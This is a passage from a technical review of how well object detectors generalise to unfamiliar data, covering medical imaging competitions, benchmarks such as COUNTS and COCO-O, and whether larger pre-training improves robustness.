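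Aubreville and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each new condition across all the detectors. Scores were 0.063 lower for cats than for dogs, 0.052 lower for tumours with spindle-shaped cells than for those whose cells form clusters, and 0.047 lower for the new Erlangen scanner than for the Vienna one. The cat sarcoma has spindle-shaped cells, and the new scanner was used only for two brain tumours from one laboratory, so the regression can't fully separate the effects of these conditions.

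#### How far the labels can be trusted

For the 2022 test set, two pathologists judged each candidate cell and a third settled disagreements. After the competition, the organisers washed the original dye out of 98 of the 100 slides and applied an antibody stain that binds to a protein in dividing cells. An expert then relabelled the slides with images of both stains on the screen.

The new labels contain 15% more mitotic figures than the old ones, and 29% of the figures in the new set were missing from the old set. Only about 1% of these additions were clear cases that the experts had overlooked. Most were borderline shapes that looked like dying cells or were out of focus, so the original image may not have contained the information needed to recognise them.

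The two original pathologists had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.70 against the new labels, and the three-person vote scored 0.76. A detector's score of 0.764 against the old labels is therefore hard to improve much, and a perfect score would mean reproducing the experts' doubtful decisions. All detectors had lower recall under the new labels, but their ranking barely changed. Label errors thus limit absolute scores more than they affect comparisons between detectors.

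Label errors could also create a false gap between domains. Cat lymphoma, whose cells are small and hard to judge, supplied 9% of the cases but about 21% of the mitotic figures that only the antibody stain revealed. Some of the detectors' apparent errors on this tumour are probably errors in the labels.

#### Outside the hotspots (2025)

In the first two competitions, a pathologist picked a suitable hotspot on each slide. Software that searches whole slides would also have to handle the rest of the slide. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports on three regions per slide: a hotspot, a random region, and a "challenging" region full of things that look like mitotic figures, such as dying cells, tissue folds and ink. The test set has 122 cases of 12 tumour types. The winner scored 0.740 overall and the organisers' baseline scored 0.688.

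These are the averages across the teams, with the last column worked out from precision and recall:

| Region | F1 | Precision | Recall | False marks per 100 true figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.735 | 0.805 | 0.682 | 17 |
| Random | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.685 | 43 |
| Challenging | 0.479 | 0.400 | 0.662 | 99 |

Recall hardly changes, so the detectors recognise dividing cells about equally well everywhere. The whole drop in performance comes from false marks. Aubreville and colleagues state that the false positive rate rose by 208%, because the share of marks that are false was 19.5% in hotspots and 60% in challenging regions. This doesn't show that detectors make three times as many false marks per square millimetre.

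The distinction matters because challenging regions contain the fewest mitotic figures. If they contained one sixth as many as hotspots, 99 false marks per 100 figures in a challenging region would be the same number per region as 17 per 100 in a hotspot, and case mix would explain the entire drop. The pathologist chose these regions for their lookalikes, so the number of false marks per region very likely did rise, but the size of the rise can't be worked out from precision alone. The same caution applies to glioblastoma, a brain tumour on which the median F1 in challenging regions was 0.010, because the test set has only 36 mitotic figures for this tumour, compared with 657 for cat lymphoma.

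Detectors have probably improved on hotspots. The average team scored about 0.69 in 2022 and 0.735 in 2025, and 100 of the 122 hotspots were the same in both years. But some of the tumour types were also more familiar by 2025, when ten of the 14 teams trained on public whole-slide datasets of mast cell tumours and breast cancer in dogs. Both types are in the test set.

### Polyps in endoscopy

Polyps are growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for them with a camera on a flexible tube, but miss some. *A multi-centre polyp detection and segmentation dataset for generalisability assessment* (Ali, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a miss rate of 26% for adenomas, the most common precursor of colon cancer.

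The PolypGen dataset comes from six hospitals in France, Italy, Norway, Britain and Egypt and covers more than 300 patients. It has 3,762 frames from around polyps and 4,275 from stretches of colon without any. The earlier competition EndoCV2021 used 1,449 of the single frames, from five of the hospitals. PolypGen adds 88 single frames from the sixth, so a researcher can train a detector on five hospitals and test it on the sixth. Repeating this with each hospital held out in turn would show whether a drop in accuracy is general or due to one unusual site.

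When a detector is tested on a held-out hospital, the endoscope, the patients, the doctor's way of moving the camera, and the stage of the procedure all change together. Some frames show a polyp that a doctor has stained blue or caught in a wire loop for removal, and a hospital that contributes many such frames has a different case mix, whatever its equipment. All six hospitals used Olympus endoscopes, though of different models, so a detector that does well on all six might still fail on another maker's images.

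The labels are fairly consistent by medical standards. Three researchers outlined the polyps under a shared set of rules, and senior gastroenterologists checked the results. But each researcher worked on a separate group of frames. If the frames were divided by hospital, part of any performance gap between hospitals could come from how each researcher drew the edge of a flat polyp. A strict IoU threshold would make these differences matter more. Having two researchers outline the same 100 frames from each hospital would show how large this effect is.

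There is also less evidence than the number of frames suggests. With 88 single frames and one polyp in each, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if every frame shows a different patient. PolypGen has another 2,225 frames in its polyp sequences, but these come from only 23 short stretches of video. Neighbouring frames show the same polyp from nearly the same angle, so a detector that fails on one polyp may miss it in dozens of frames in a row. The sixth hospital has 432 of these frames, or only four or five sequences if they are of average length.

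*A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection* (2026) describes EndoCV2022, which gave teams frames from sequences and tested how well their detectors generalised across six centres. The organisers also plotted the images by visual similarity to show how the centres differ. Neither such a plot nor the FID shows how hard the images are for a detector. Margins of error for video results should be based on the number of patients or polyps rather than the number of frames.

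### Masses in mammograms

Garrucho and colleagues trained eight types of detector to find masses, which are lumps that may be cancer, in mammograms. They trained the detectors on images from Hologic machines in OPTIMAM, a British screening database, and tested them on five other groups of mammograms.

| Group | Country | Patients' cases | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM, Hologic (training) | UK | 1,924 | 3,603 |
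| OPTIMAM, Philips | UK | 208 | 419 |
| OPTIMAM, Siemens | UK | 65 | 126 |
| OPTIMAM, GE | UK | 45 | 85 |
| INbreast (Siemens) | Portugal | 50 | 116 |
| BCDR (Siemens) | Portugal | 90 | 199 |

These groups help to separate causes. The four OPTIMAM groups share a country and a database, so differences between them should come largely from the machines. The INbreast and BCDR images came from the same Siemens system, a MammoNovation, so if a detector did well on INbreast and badly on BCDR, the manufacturer could not be the reason.

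Differences in case mix could also change a detector's results from one hospital to another. BCDR has the youngest patients, 55% of its masses are benign, and 15% are less than 5 millimetres across. Suppose a detector finds 90% of larger masses and 50% of those under 5 millimetres. At a hospital where 5% of masses are that small, it finds 88% overall. With BCDR's 15%, it finds 84%, even though the detector and the images of any given mass are the same. Garrucho and colleagues list age, breast density, and the size and malignancy of the mass among the differences that most affect detection. Comparing hospitals only on masses of similar size would remove part of this effect.

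BCDR and INbreast also differ in how they were labeled. Biopsies confirmed the masses in BCDR, while most lesions in INbreast have only a radiologist's assessment. This affects the benign and malignant labels more than the positions of the boxes, so it may not change the detection score much.

Garrucho and colleagues also designed a training procedure that needs no images from the new hospital. In four of the five test groups, it did better than taking a trained detector and continuing its training on images from the new group. However, the continued training had little data. The whole GE group has 85 masses, and some have to be kept for testing, so a detector trained this way is a poor target-trained reference. The small groups also limit precision, since with 85 masses, finding one more raises sensitivity by 1.2 points.

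### When a cut-off fails at a new hospital

A confidence cut-off that works at one hospital can fail at another even if the detector ranks true findings above false ones equally well at both. An invented example with dividing cells shows the two ways this can happen. The cut-off is 0.6 at all three hospitals.

| Hospital | True figures per case | Share found | False marks per case | Total marks per case | F1 |
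|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 80% | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Paler scans | 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Fewer dividing cells | 2 | 80% | 2 | 3.6 | 0.57 |

At the original hospital, the two missed figures and the two false marks cancel out, so the count is right. At the hospital with paler scans, all confidence scores are lower but their order is the same, as in the earlier fog example. The detector therefore reports about half the true count, which could make an aggressive tumour look slow-growing. Lowering the cut-off to, say, 0.4 restores the original result.

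At the hospital with fewer dividing cells, the confidence scores and the FROC curve are the same as at the original hospital. But the two false marks per case now outnumber the 1.6 correct ones, and the total count is 3.6, nearly twice the true count of 2. Raising the cut-off until the detector finds 50% of the figures, with 0.5 false marks per case, would bring the count down to 1.5. The F1 would stay at 0.57, because the detector would then miss more of the real figures. No cut-off restores the original F1 unless the detector also gets better at telling real figures from false ones.

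The MIDOG results probably include cases of both. In 2021, one team's F1 fell from 0.738 on scanner A to 0.375 on scanner D. Aubreville and colleagues list that team's detector among five for which the new colours seem to have distorted the confidence scores. The 2025 results on random and challenging regions look more like those from the hospital with fewer dividing cells, because recall stayed steady while precision fell.

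A hospital can check for either problem by labelling some of its own images and using them to choose a new cut-off. This takes far fewer images than retraining. If each case has two mitotic figures, 50 labelled cases contain 100 figures, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. In screening, where most images show no disease, collecting 100 true findings could take thousands of images.

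### What reduced the loss

Adding more varied training data had the largest effect, as the two RetinaNets from 2022 show, although the one trained on more varied data also benefited from altered stain colours. But more data doesn't always help. When the winning team of 2022 added an older breast cancer dataset, its score fell from 0.764 to 0.749, and Aubreville and colleagues suspect that the dataset's different labelling process caused the drop. Ali and colleagues warn that training polyp detectors on combined data from many centres can improve generalisation but also risks more false alarms.

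The evidence that adjusting colours helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. Stain normalisation converts all slides to one standard colouring, while stain augmentation varies the colours at random during training. The winner in 2021 used a method similar to augmentation, which swapped coarse colour patterns between images but kept their fine structure. The runner-up used normalisation and scored almost the same, 0.747, but two other teams that also used it scored about 0.71. The entries differ in too many other ways to credit any one technique. The direct comparison in 2021 is also ambiguous, because domain-adversarial training raised the baseline's overall F1 by 0.02 but helped most on the familiar scanner A and slightly lowered the score on the new scanner F.

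The organisers of the 2025 competition ran a much better test by switching off single components in the teams' software. Combining several models instead of using one raised F1 by 0.015 on average, and by 0.022 in the challenging regions. Averaging a model's output over rotated or flipped copies of an image added only 0.003 and took considerable extra computing time.

#### Large pre-trained models

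A DINOv2 backbone brought a large improvement on the driving benchmark, but there is much less evidence for medical detection. *RF-DETR for Robust Mitotic Figure Detection* (2025) describes an entry to the 2025 competition that used a DINOv2 backbone. The entry came ninth with an F1 of 0.693, barely above the organisers' baseline at 0.688, even though the baseline had trained on fewer datasets. It ranked fourth by area under the FROC curve, but was again only slightly ahead of the baseline.

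This result is a weak test of pre-training. The team ran out of time to add a planned second network to filter out false marks, which were the main problem for most detectors in this competition. DINOv2 also learned from general images rather than images of tissue. The competition reports no score on familiar slides, so we can't tell whether the backbone reduced the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar slides or just left overall accuracy about the same.

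There seem to be no comparable results for polyps and mammograms. A proper test would be to train one detector three times on the same slides, starting from ImageNet weights, from DINOv2 and from a model pre-trained on tissue images, and compare the scores on slides from familiar and unfamiliar laboratories. The MIDOG data would suit this test as long as the researchers kept every slide from one laboratory out of both pre-training and training.

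## Whether larger pre-training helps only on familiar data

Li and colleagues write that large models and extensive pre-training data substantially improve performance on familiar data, but that significant limitations persist on unfamiliar data. This could mean that even heavily pre-trained detectors lose a lot of accuracy under distribution shift or, more strongly, that extra pre-training helps mostly on familiar data. In discussing their results, they come close to the stronger claim, writing that more pre-training data "does not yield significant improvements in generalization".

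If only the weaker reading is right, a detector whose backbone had more pre-training is still worth choosing for unfamiliar images, though the extra pre-training won't remove the loss. If the stronger reading is right, the extra pre-training brings little benefit on those images.

The stronger reading needs three premises:

1. Larger pre-training raises ID scores substantially.
2. It does little for OOD scores.
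3. The comparison isolates pre-training, so nothing else explains the scores.

### Pre-training in COUNTS

To test the effect of pre-training, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet from four sets of starting weights. The first, the standard choice, comes from ImageNet-1k, the usual ImageNet subset of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The second comes from the same images and labels but a newer training recipe. The third comes from MoCov2, a self-supervised method that uses the same images without labels and trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same image. The fourth comes from ImageNet-21k, which has roughly ten times as many images and about 21,000 classes.

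The table gives the published scores, with the plain mean of the six domain scores in the last column.

| Detector | Starting weights | Validation (ID) | Held-out domains, published average | Held-out domains, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ImageNet-1k | 30.1 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 32.3 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ImageNet-1k, MoCov2 | 29.8 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
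| Faster R-CNN | ImageNet-21k | 31.3 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| RetinaNet | ImageNet-1k | 30.9 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| RetinaNet | ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 32.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| RetinaNet | ImageNet-1k, MoCov2 | 30.3 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| RetinaNet | ImageNet-21k | 31.3 | 14.6 | 15.0 |

Only the ImageNet-21k rows test the effect of more data. For Faster R-CNN, the larger dataset adds 1.2 points on familiar images and 0.5 on the held-out domains. The first gain is too small to support the premise that larger pre-training raises ID scores a lot. The second fits the premise that OOD scores rise little, but the relative gains are nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.5%. These detectors score about half as much on the held-out domains as on familiar images, so a change that raises both scores by the same proportion adds about half as many points on the held-out domains, which can easily look like a benefit confined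 to familiar data.

Even these small gains may not be real. COUNTS seems to list both ImageNet-1k set-ups twice, and the two validation scores for each detector differ by 2.2 points, more than the gain from ImageNet-21k. If the other ImageNet-1k scores are used as the baselines, ImageNet-21k would raise Faster R-CNN's score by 3.4 points and lower RetinaNet's by 1.8.

The ImageNet-21k rows for the two detectors also match in all eight published numbers (the validation score, six domain scores and the average). This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so somebody probably copied one row into the other. If so, we have a result for only one detector and don't know which.

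#### An average that is too high

Li and colleagues report that the newer training recipe in this experiment raised Faster R-CNN's score on the held-out domains by 2.67 points, or 18.9%, without any extra images. They conclude that training methods matter much more than the amount of data.

The six domain scores don't support a gain of that size. With the newer recipe, Faster R-CNN gains 1.7 points on sky, 1.7 on dim images, 0.8 on grass, 0.7 on occlusion, 0.6 on water and 0.3 on handmade objects. An average with fixed weights can't rise by more than the largest of these gains, 1.7 points. The plain mean rises by 1.0 point, or 6.6%. RetinaNet has the same problem. Its published gain is 2.5 points, but its largest gain on any domain is 1.9 and its plain mean rises by 1.0.

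The published average is about 1.0 point above the plain mean in the two rows for the newer recipe, but 0.4 to 0.6 points below it in the other six. An error in those two averages seems more likely than a different method of averaging. Li and colleagues may have calculated the average over all the test images together, in which case it would not be a weighted average of the six scores, but that wouldn't obviously explain why only these two rows differ so much from the others.

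After this correction, the newer recipe still helps more than ImageNet-21k, but for Faster R-CNN the difference is well under a point (1.0 against 0.3, using plain means). Nothing in the experiment has much effect on robustness itself, since the detectors in all eight rows keep between 45% and 49% of their validation score on the held-out domains.

#### Which DINO?

The two best entries in COUNTS are DINO and DINOv2. DINO scores 38.4 on validation images and 21.3 on the held-out domains, and DINOv2 scores 38.9 and 21.3. DETR, the next best, scores 34.8 and 16.8. DINO's lead over DETR is larger on unfamiliar images (4.5 points) than on familiar ones (3.6). DINO keeps 55% of its validation score on the held-out domains, compared with 48% for DETR.

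Whether this is evidence about pre-training depends on which system "DINO" refers to. The name could mean the self-supervised method for training backbones that preceded DINOv2, or an unrelated DETR-type detector that also appears in COCO-O. Li and colleagues cite the self-supervised method beside the scores, but their appendix cites the detector while describing a self-supervised method with a teacher and a student network.

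The self-supervised method is the more likely meaning. It fits the description and the citation beside the scores, and Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that training strategies matter as well as architecture. But a backbone can't output boxes alone, and Li and colleagues don't state which neck and head they attached or how large the backbones were. The configuration files for these two runs would settle the question.

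If it was the detector, its lead over DETR may come from a better design, so the comparison doesn't test pre-training. If it was the self-supervised method, the result conflicts with the conclusion that self-supervised pre-training does not help generalisation. Only MoCov2 would then support that conclusion, while two other self-supervised methods produced the best OOD scores in the benchmark.

On that second interpretation, the comparison between DINO and DINOv2 would be the best evidence in COUNTS for the stronger reading. DINOv2 was pre-trained on far more images, yet it scores only 0.5 points higher on familiar images and no higher on unfamiliar ones. But the 0.5-point difference is well within the apparent noise, and the two backbones may also differ in size.

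#### The multimodal models

The claim in the abstract also covers multimodal language models, which COUNTS tests separately. For these models, Li and colleagues define a distribution shift as a difference between the worked examples in the prompt and the test image, because nobody outside the companies that built the models knows what they were trained on. In one test, the model has to name the object in a marked box. Gemini-1.5-Flash was right 57.0% of the time without any examples. With two examples whose labels followed a different distribution, its accuracy fell to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

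The test shows that misleading examples can badly hurt a heavily pre-trained model's performance. It compares prompts rather than amounts of pre-training, so it doesn't show that extra pre-training fails to help on unfamiliar images.

### The same change on COCO-O

Mao and colleagues ran a similar experiment two years earlier. They kept the ResNet-50 backbone and varied the pre-training. Besides the four kinds of weights above, they tried weights from SwAV (another self-supervised method) and pre-trained the whole detector on Objects365, a large set of photographs with labelled boxes. They also trained one Faster R-CNN from scratch for about six times as long as usual.

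| Pre-training | Faster R-CNN: COCO | COCO-O | RetinaNet: COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, longer training | 37.2 | 16.1 | – | – |
| ImageNet-1k | 37.4 | 16.4 | 36.5 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, newer recipe | 40.8 | 19.0 | 39.0 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, MoCov2 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 36.2 | 16.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, SwAV | 38.6 | 15.5 | 38.7 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 38.9 | 18.7 | 38.2 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, then Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | 41.0 | 18.7 |

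Pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raises Faster R-CNN's score by 1.5 points on COCO and 2.3 on COCO-O, and RetinaNet's by 1.7 and 1.5. Under the formula for effective robustness, COCO gains of this size should raise COCO-O scores by only 0.7 or 0.8 points. Both detectors therefore improve more on unfamiliar images than their COCO gains would predict, which contradicts the claim that larger pre-training helps only on familiar data.

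Pre-training on Objects365 helps more on COCO (4.7 points for Faster R-CNN) than on COCO-O (2.9). The formula predicts 2.1 of those 2.9 points and nearly all of RetinaNet's 2.1-point gain. This is probably because Objects365, like COCO, consists mostly of ordinary photographs with bounding boxes, so it improves a detector in general without specially preparing it for sketches or tattoos. Of the COCO-O results, this is the closest to the pattern reported for COUNTS, though the OOD gain is still worthwhile.

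SwAV is the one method in the table that clearly helps only on familiar data. It raises the two detectors' COCO scores by 1.2 and 2.2 points and lowers their COCO-O scores by 0.9 and 0.6. It uses the same images as MoCov2, so the cause must be how it learns from them rather than the amount of data. The newer training recipe also uses no extra images, yet it does at least as well as ImageNet-21k on COCO-O. The amount of pre-training data is therefore only one factor, and it isn't the most important one within this range.

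#### Why the two experiments differ

In separate studies, pre-training a Faster R-CNN on ImageNet-21k added 2.3 points on COCO-O but only 0.5 on COUNTS's held-out domains. The gains may differ because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of shift, since the gain also varies within COCO-O. Faster R-CNN gains 5.0 points in bad weather, 3.3 on handmade objects and 2.7 on paintings, but only 0.1 on sketches. RetinaNet also gains most on weather and handmade objects and nothing on sketches.

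As with the backbones, the result on the handmade domain is evidence against this explanation. On COUNTS's handmade domain, Faster R-CNN loses 0.2 points with ImageNet-21k pre-training. That small loss could be noise, but noise would be less likely to hide a gain of 3.3 points.

Another possibility is that Li and colleagues trained their detectors for so long that the starting weights no longer mattered much. Their eight training domains contain about 157,000 images, excluding the 10% reserved for validation and testing. Sixty passes over these make about 9.4 million image views, compared with 1.4 million for the usual COCO schedule of 12 passes over 118,000 images. The Faster R-CNN trained from scratch for about six times the usual schedule (8.5 million views if that schedule was 12 passes) came within 0.3 points of the pre-trained one on both COCO and COCO-O. Since long training can make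 up for having no ImageNet weights, it might also hide the difference between good weights and better ones.

This would also explain why ImageNet-21k added so little on COUNTS's familiar images. But the explanation depends on the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that uses errors to update the weights), and Li and colleagues don't name the optimiser. Repeating the comparison with 12 passes instead of 60 would test it with little compute.

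### Much larger pre-training

ImageNet-21k is small by current standards, and ResNet-50 is a small backbone. The case for large pre-trained models rests on larger-scale detectors, and COUNTS includes few, if any. Mao and colleagues' comparison includes pairs of detectors with the same type of backbone but very different training data. The detectors GLIP and FIBER learned from huge numbers of images paired with text.

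| Backbone | Detector | Pre-trained on image-text pairs | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Faster R-CNN | no | 42.5 | 21.1 |
| Swin-T | GLIP-T | yes | 46.6 | 29.1 |
| Swin-B | Cascade Mask R-CNN | no | 51.9 | 25.5 |
| Swin-B | FIBER-B | yes | 49.5 | 33.7 |
| Swin-L | QueryInst | no | 55.5 | 33.2 |
| Swin-L | GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 |

FIBER-B scores 2.4 points lower than Cascade Mask R-CNN on COCO but 8.2 points higher on COCO-O. GLIP-L scores 4.1 points lower than QueryInst on COCO but 14.8 points higher on COCO-O. In both pairs, the detector with more pre-training is worse on familiar images and much better on unfamiliar ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training helps only on familiar data. The pairs are not controlled experiments, because the heads and training settings also differ and QueryInst used some additional data. But head design rarely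 changed COCO-O scores by more than about 2 points in the experiments with Faster R-CNN, so it is unlikely to explain the 14.8-point gap.

EVA, a backbone with about a billion parameters, led the COCO-O ranking in 2023. The detector built on it scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, keeping 90% of its score. Among the detectors trained only on ImageNet-1k and COCO, ViTDet-H had the highest effective robustness, scoring 58.7 on COCO and 34.3 on COCO-O. EVA beat it by 5.5 points on COCO and 23.5 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues say that scaling up models and data is still the most direct and effective way to improve out-of-distribution generalisation in detection, but they warn that such detectors may have seen similar images in training.

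#### DINOv3 and SAM 3

Later systems have closed most of the remaining gap on COCO-O. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe a self-supervised backbone with 7 billion parameters. To build a detector, they froze the backbone's weights and trained only a DETR-type decoder with 100 million parameters, for 23 passes over Objects365 and then 12 over COCO. They compared it with four detectors that also use large backbones but whose developers had fine-tuned the whole network. Two of these use EVA-02, one uses PEspatial and one uses InternImage-G. The InternImage-G detector has no COCO-O score because its developers have not released the model.

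*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector zero-shot. The model finds and outlines every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", so it was scored on COCO by typing in the class names, without fine-tuning on that dataset.

| System | Training on COCO | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | whole detector | 64.2 | 57.8 | 90% |
| EVA-02 with Cascade | whole detector | 64.1 | 63.6 | 99% |
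| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | whole detector | 65.4 | 63.7 | 97% |
| PEspatial with DETA | whole detector | 65.3 | 64.0 | 98% |
| DINOv3 | decoder only | 65.6 | 66.4 | 101% |
| SAM 3 | none | 56.4 | 55.7 | 99% |

From EVA to DINOv3, the COCO score rose by 1.4 points and the COCO-O score by 8.6. The COCO score may have risen less partly because it is near a ceiling. Siméoni and colleagues describe performance on COCO as mostly saturated, and a detector that scores 64 may have little left to gain, for example because some of its remaining "errors" are mistakes in COCO's labels. But a ceiling on COCO can't explain why COCO-O scores rose, and they are now more than three times the standard Faster R-CNN's score.

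DINOv3 scores higher on COCO-O than on COCO, though its decoder trained on COCO's photographs. The shift may still lower its score, because COCO-O's images contain fewer objects than COCO's and so may be easier for a detector that can already cope with sketches and cartoons. If a detector trained on thousands of images like COCO-O's could reach 75, DINOv3 would be losing about 9 points to the shift. Nobody has published such a reference score, so the existing scores show only that DINOv3 works about as well on these images as on COCO's.

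SAM 3 scores about 9 points lower than DINOv3 on COCO. DINOv3's decoder has learned how COCO's annotators draw boxes and what they count as each class, while SAM 3 is given only the class names. Yet SAM 3's COCO-O score is almost as high as EVA's, and only 0.7 points below its own COCO score. COCO is in a sense another unfamiliar test set for SAM 3, so a small gap is less surprising than it would be for a detector fine-tuned on COCO.

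#### What the extra data contributed

Comparing these systems does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because each new one also changed the backbone, the head and the resolution. SAM 3 reports some shorter runs that keep the model fixed and vary its training data. It scores them on its own benchmark from 0 to 100, combining how well the model outlines objects with how well it judges whether the named object is in the image.

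Trained on 15 existing datasets, the model scored 23.7. Adding a large set that software had labelled raised this to 32.8, adding a smaller, more carefully labelled set instead raised it to 45.5, and using everything gave 47.4. The careful labels helped far more than the automatic ones, despite being far fewer (52 million outlines against 1.4 billion). The developers also report that both kinds of data helped on test sets inside and outside the training domains. This is about as direct a test of the stronger reading as these sources offer, but it concerns SAM 3's main training rather than the pre-training of its backbone.

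Another experiment excluded all pictures of food and drink from training, then added some back. Performance on food and drink improved as more were added, so images from the target domain still helped even with this very broad training. Labels that software had produced and checked worked nearly as well as human labels and eventually matched them. Unchecked labels helped much less.

#### Size without more data

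"Larger pre-training" can mean a larger model or more data, and the two don't always have the same effect. EVA-02, with 300 million parameters, scores 63.6 on COCO-O, well above the much larger EVA. DINOv3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as EVA-02 but scores less than 3 points higher. A backbone's training therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

*SULAND v2*, a study of landmine detection published in July 2026, also found that larger models were not consistently better, so the COCO-O ranking may not hold in a specialised field. The result is weaker evidence about pre-training data, because small and large versions of the same detector are often trained on the same images.

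### Why the answer may depend on the shift

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) study image classifiers and offer a rule of thumb for when pre-training helps. A model can fail under a shift because it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data, or because it learned a misleading clue from biased training data. They find that pre-training can help with poor extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data.

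A simple linear model shows why this could be so. Suppose a model computes a score for "dog" from two features:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> measures how much grass is in the picture and *x*<sub>2</sub> how much it contains the outline of a dog drawn in ink. Fine-tuning reduces the squared error in small steps, each of which changes a weight by

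Δ*w*<sub>*j*</sub> = −*η*(*s* − *y*)*x*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *y* is the right answer and *η* sets the size of the step. If none of the fine-tuning images is a drawing, *x*<sub>2</sub> is always 0, and so is every change to *w*<sub>2</sub>. The weight keeps the value it had after pre-training. A model that learned *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 from drawings on the web can still recognise a drawn dog, while one that started with *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0 can't.

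The weight on grass, *w*<sub>1</sub>, behaves differently. If most dogs in the fine-tuning images stand on grass, enough training steps will bring *w*<sub>1</sub> to the value that best fits those images, wherever it started. Even if pre-training had correctly taught the model to ignore grass, fine-tuning would teach it to rely on grass. This is only a tendency in real detectors, because they are not linear and training also changes their features.

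COCO-O mostly tests extrapolation, since COCO contains few sketches, tattoos or origami animals. By this rule, pre-training should help a lot on COCO-O, and it does. The rule is harder to apply to COUNTS, because its training images already show some grass and sky, so some of its held-out domains require less extrapolation than their names suggest. If detectors lose accuracy on those domains because objects and backgrounds occur together in different proportions than in training, more pre-training may help less. Nobody has tested this conjecture, and it doesn't cover the handmade domain.

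The edited images of Zlotnikov and colleagues would better test the other half of the rule. A detector that misses a dog because the background is unusual may have learned from COCO itself to rely on the background. If the rule holds for detectors, a DINOv3 detector that loses little performance on COCO-O could still miss many dogs on unusual backgrounds.

Results from other fields give mixed support to the idea that larger pre-training helps only on familiar data. In the driving experiments in *GIFT*, a DINOv2 backbone nearly doubled a Faster R-CNN's score on corrupted street photographs but hardly changed its score on clean ones. The fog and noise in the corrupted photographs were missing from the training images, so pre-training helped almost only where the detector had to extrapolate. In the competition on dividing cells, an entry with a DINOv2 backbone barely beat the organisers' baseline,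 perhaps because DINOv2's general training images contain too little that resembles stained tissue.

### What fine-tuning can undo

A detector can also lose robustness after pre-training. The clearest sign is in the SAM 3 comparison, which includes two versions of OWLv2, an earlier zero-shot detector.

| Version of OWLv2 | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training on LVIS | 38.2 | 42.4 | 111% |
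| Partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | 52% |

LVIS is a dataset that labels COCO's photographs with many more classes. The version trained on it scores 7.9 points higher on COCO but 18.5 points lower on COCO-O. Despite its large-scale pre-training, it keeps about the same share of its COCO score on COCO-O as detectors from years earlier. Someone who tested only this version could reasonably conclude that pre-training helps only on familiar data. The two versions may differ in other ways, so LVIS may not account for the whole 18.5-point drop, but a drop this large is a strong reason to check the effect of fine-tuning before attributing the drop to pre-training.

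*WiSE-OD* (2025) examines the same problem in infrared images. Large infrared datasets are scarce, so developers usually start with a detector trained on colour photographs and fine-tune it on infrared ones. This improves ordinary accuracy but can reduce robustness. The proposed remedy is to average the weights of the detector before and after fine-tuning:

*θ* = (1 − *λ*)*θ*<sub>before</sub> + *λθ*<sub>after</sub>

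With *λ* = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.8 becomes 0.5 in the averaged detector. This detector needs no further training and runs as fast as either original. In the experiments, it was more robust to corrupted infrared images than the fine-tuned detector was. The corruptions were synthetic, so this is weaker evidence about natural shifts, but it suggests that fine-tuning had overwritten something useful.

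Freezing the backbone, as Siméoni and colleagues did, is a stricter way to prevent this, and may partly explain why DINOv3 has the best COCO-O score in the comparison. Freezing can't be essential, though, because the EVA-02 and PEspatial detectors also keep 97% to 99% of their COCO scores, and their developers fine-tuned every part. Perhaps a network with very good initial features needs only small changes to fit COCO, or perhaps fine-tuning on both Objects365 and COCO does less damage than fine-tuning on one narrow dataset. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

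COUNTS is well suited to testing whether larger pre-training helps only on familiar data, because it is large enough for training and its detectors all fine-tune on the same images. Researchers could take several DINOv3-style backbones that differ only in how much data they learned from, attach the same decoder to each, and train each detector on the eight domains twice, once with the backbone frozen and once with it fine-tuned. If extra pre-training data raised the OOD score only in the frozen runs, fine-tuning would be the main reason that COUNTS found so little benefit. If it raised only the validation score in both sets of runs, that would be the first good evidence that the benefit is limited to familiar data.

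## What "out of distribution" means when the training data are vast or unknown

"Out of distribution" (OOD) describes a relation between a test set and a training set, so the same COCO-O images can be OOD for one detector and nearly in-distribution for another. For example, a sketch of a dog is OOD for a detector trained only on COCO's photographs, but may not be for one pre-trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because the web has many sketches of dogs. If developers don't publish their training data, outsiders can't tell whether the COCO-O images are OOD for their detector.

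COCO-O's images came from the public web, and Mao and colleagues warn that the detectors ranked highest on it may have trained on similar images. They conclude that researchers should work on more robust algorithms instead of relying solely on larger training sets. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the large detectors gained from their training data.

### Copies and near neighbours

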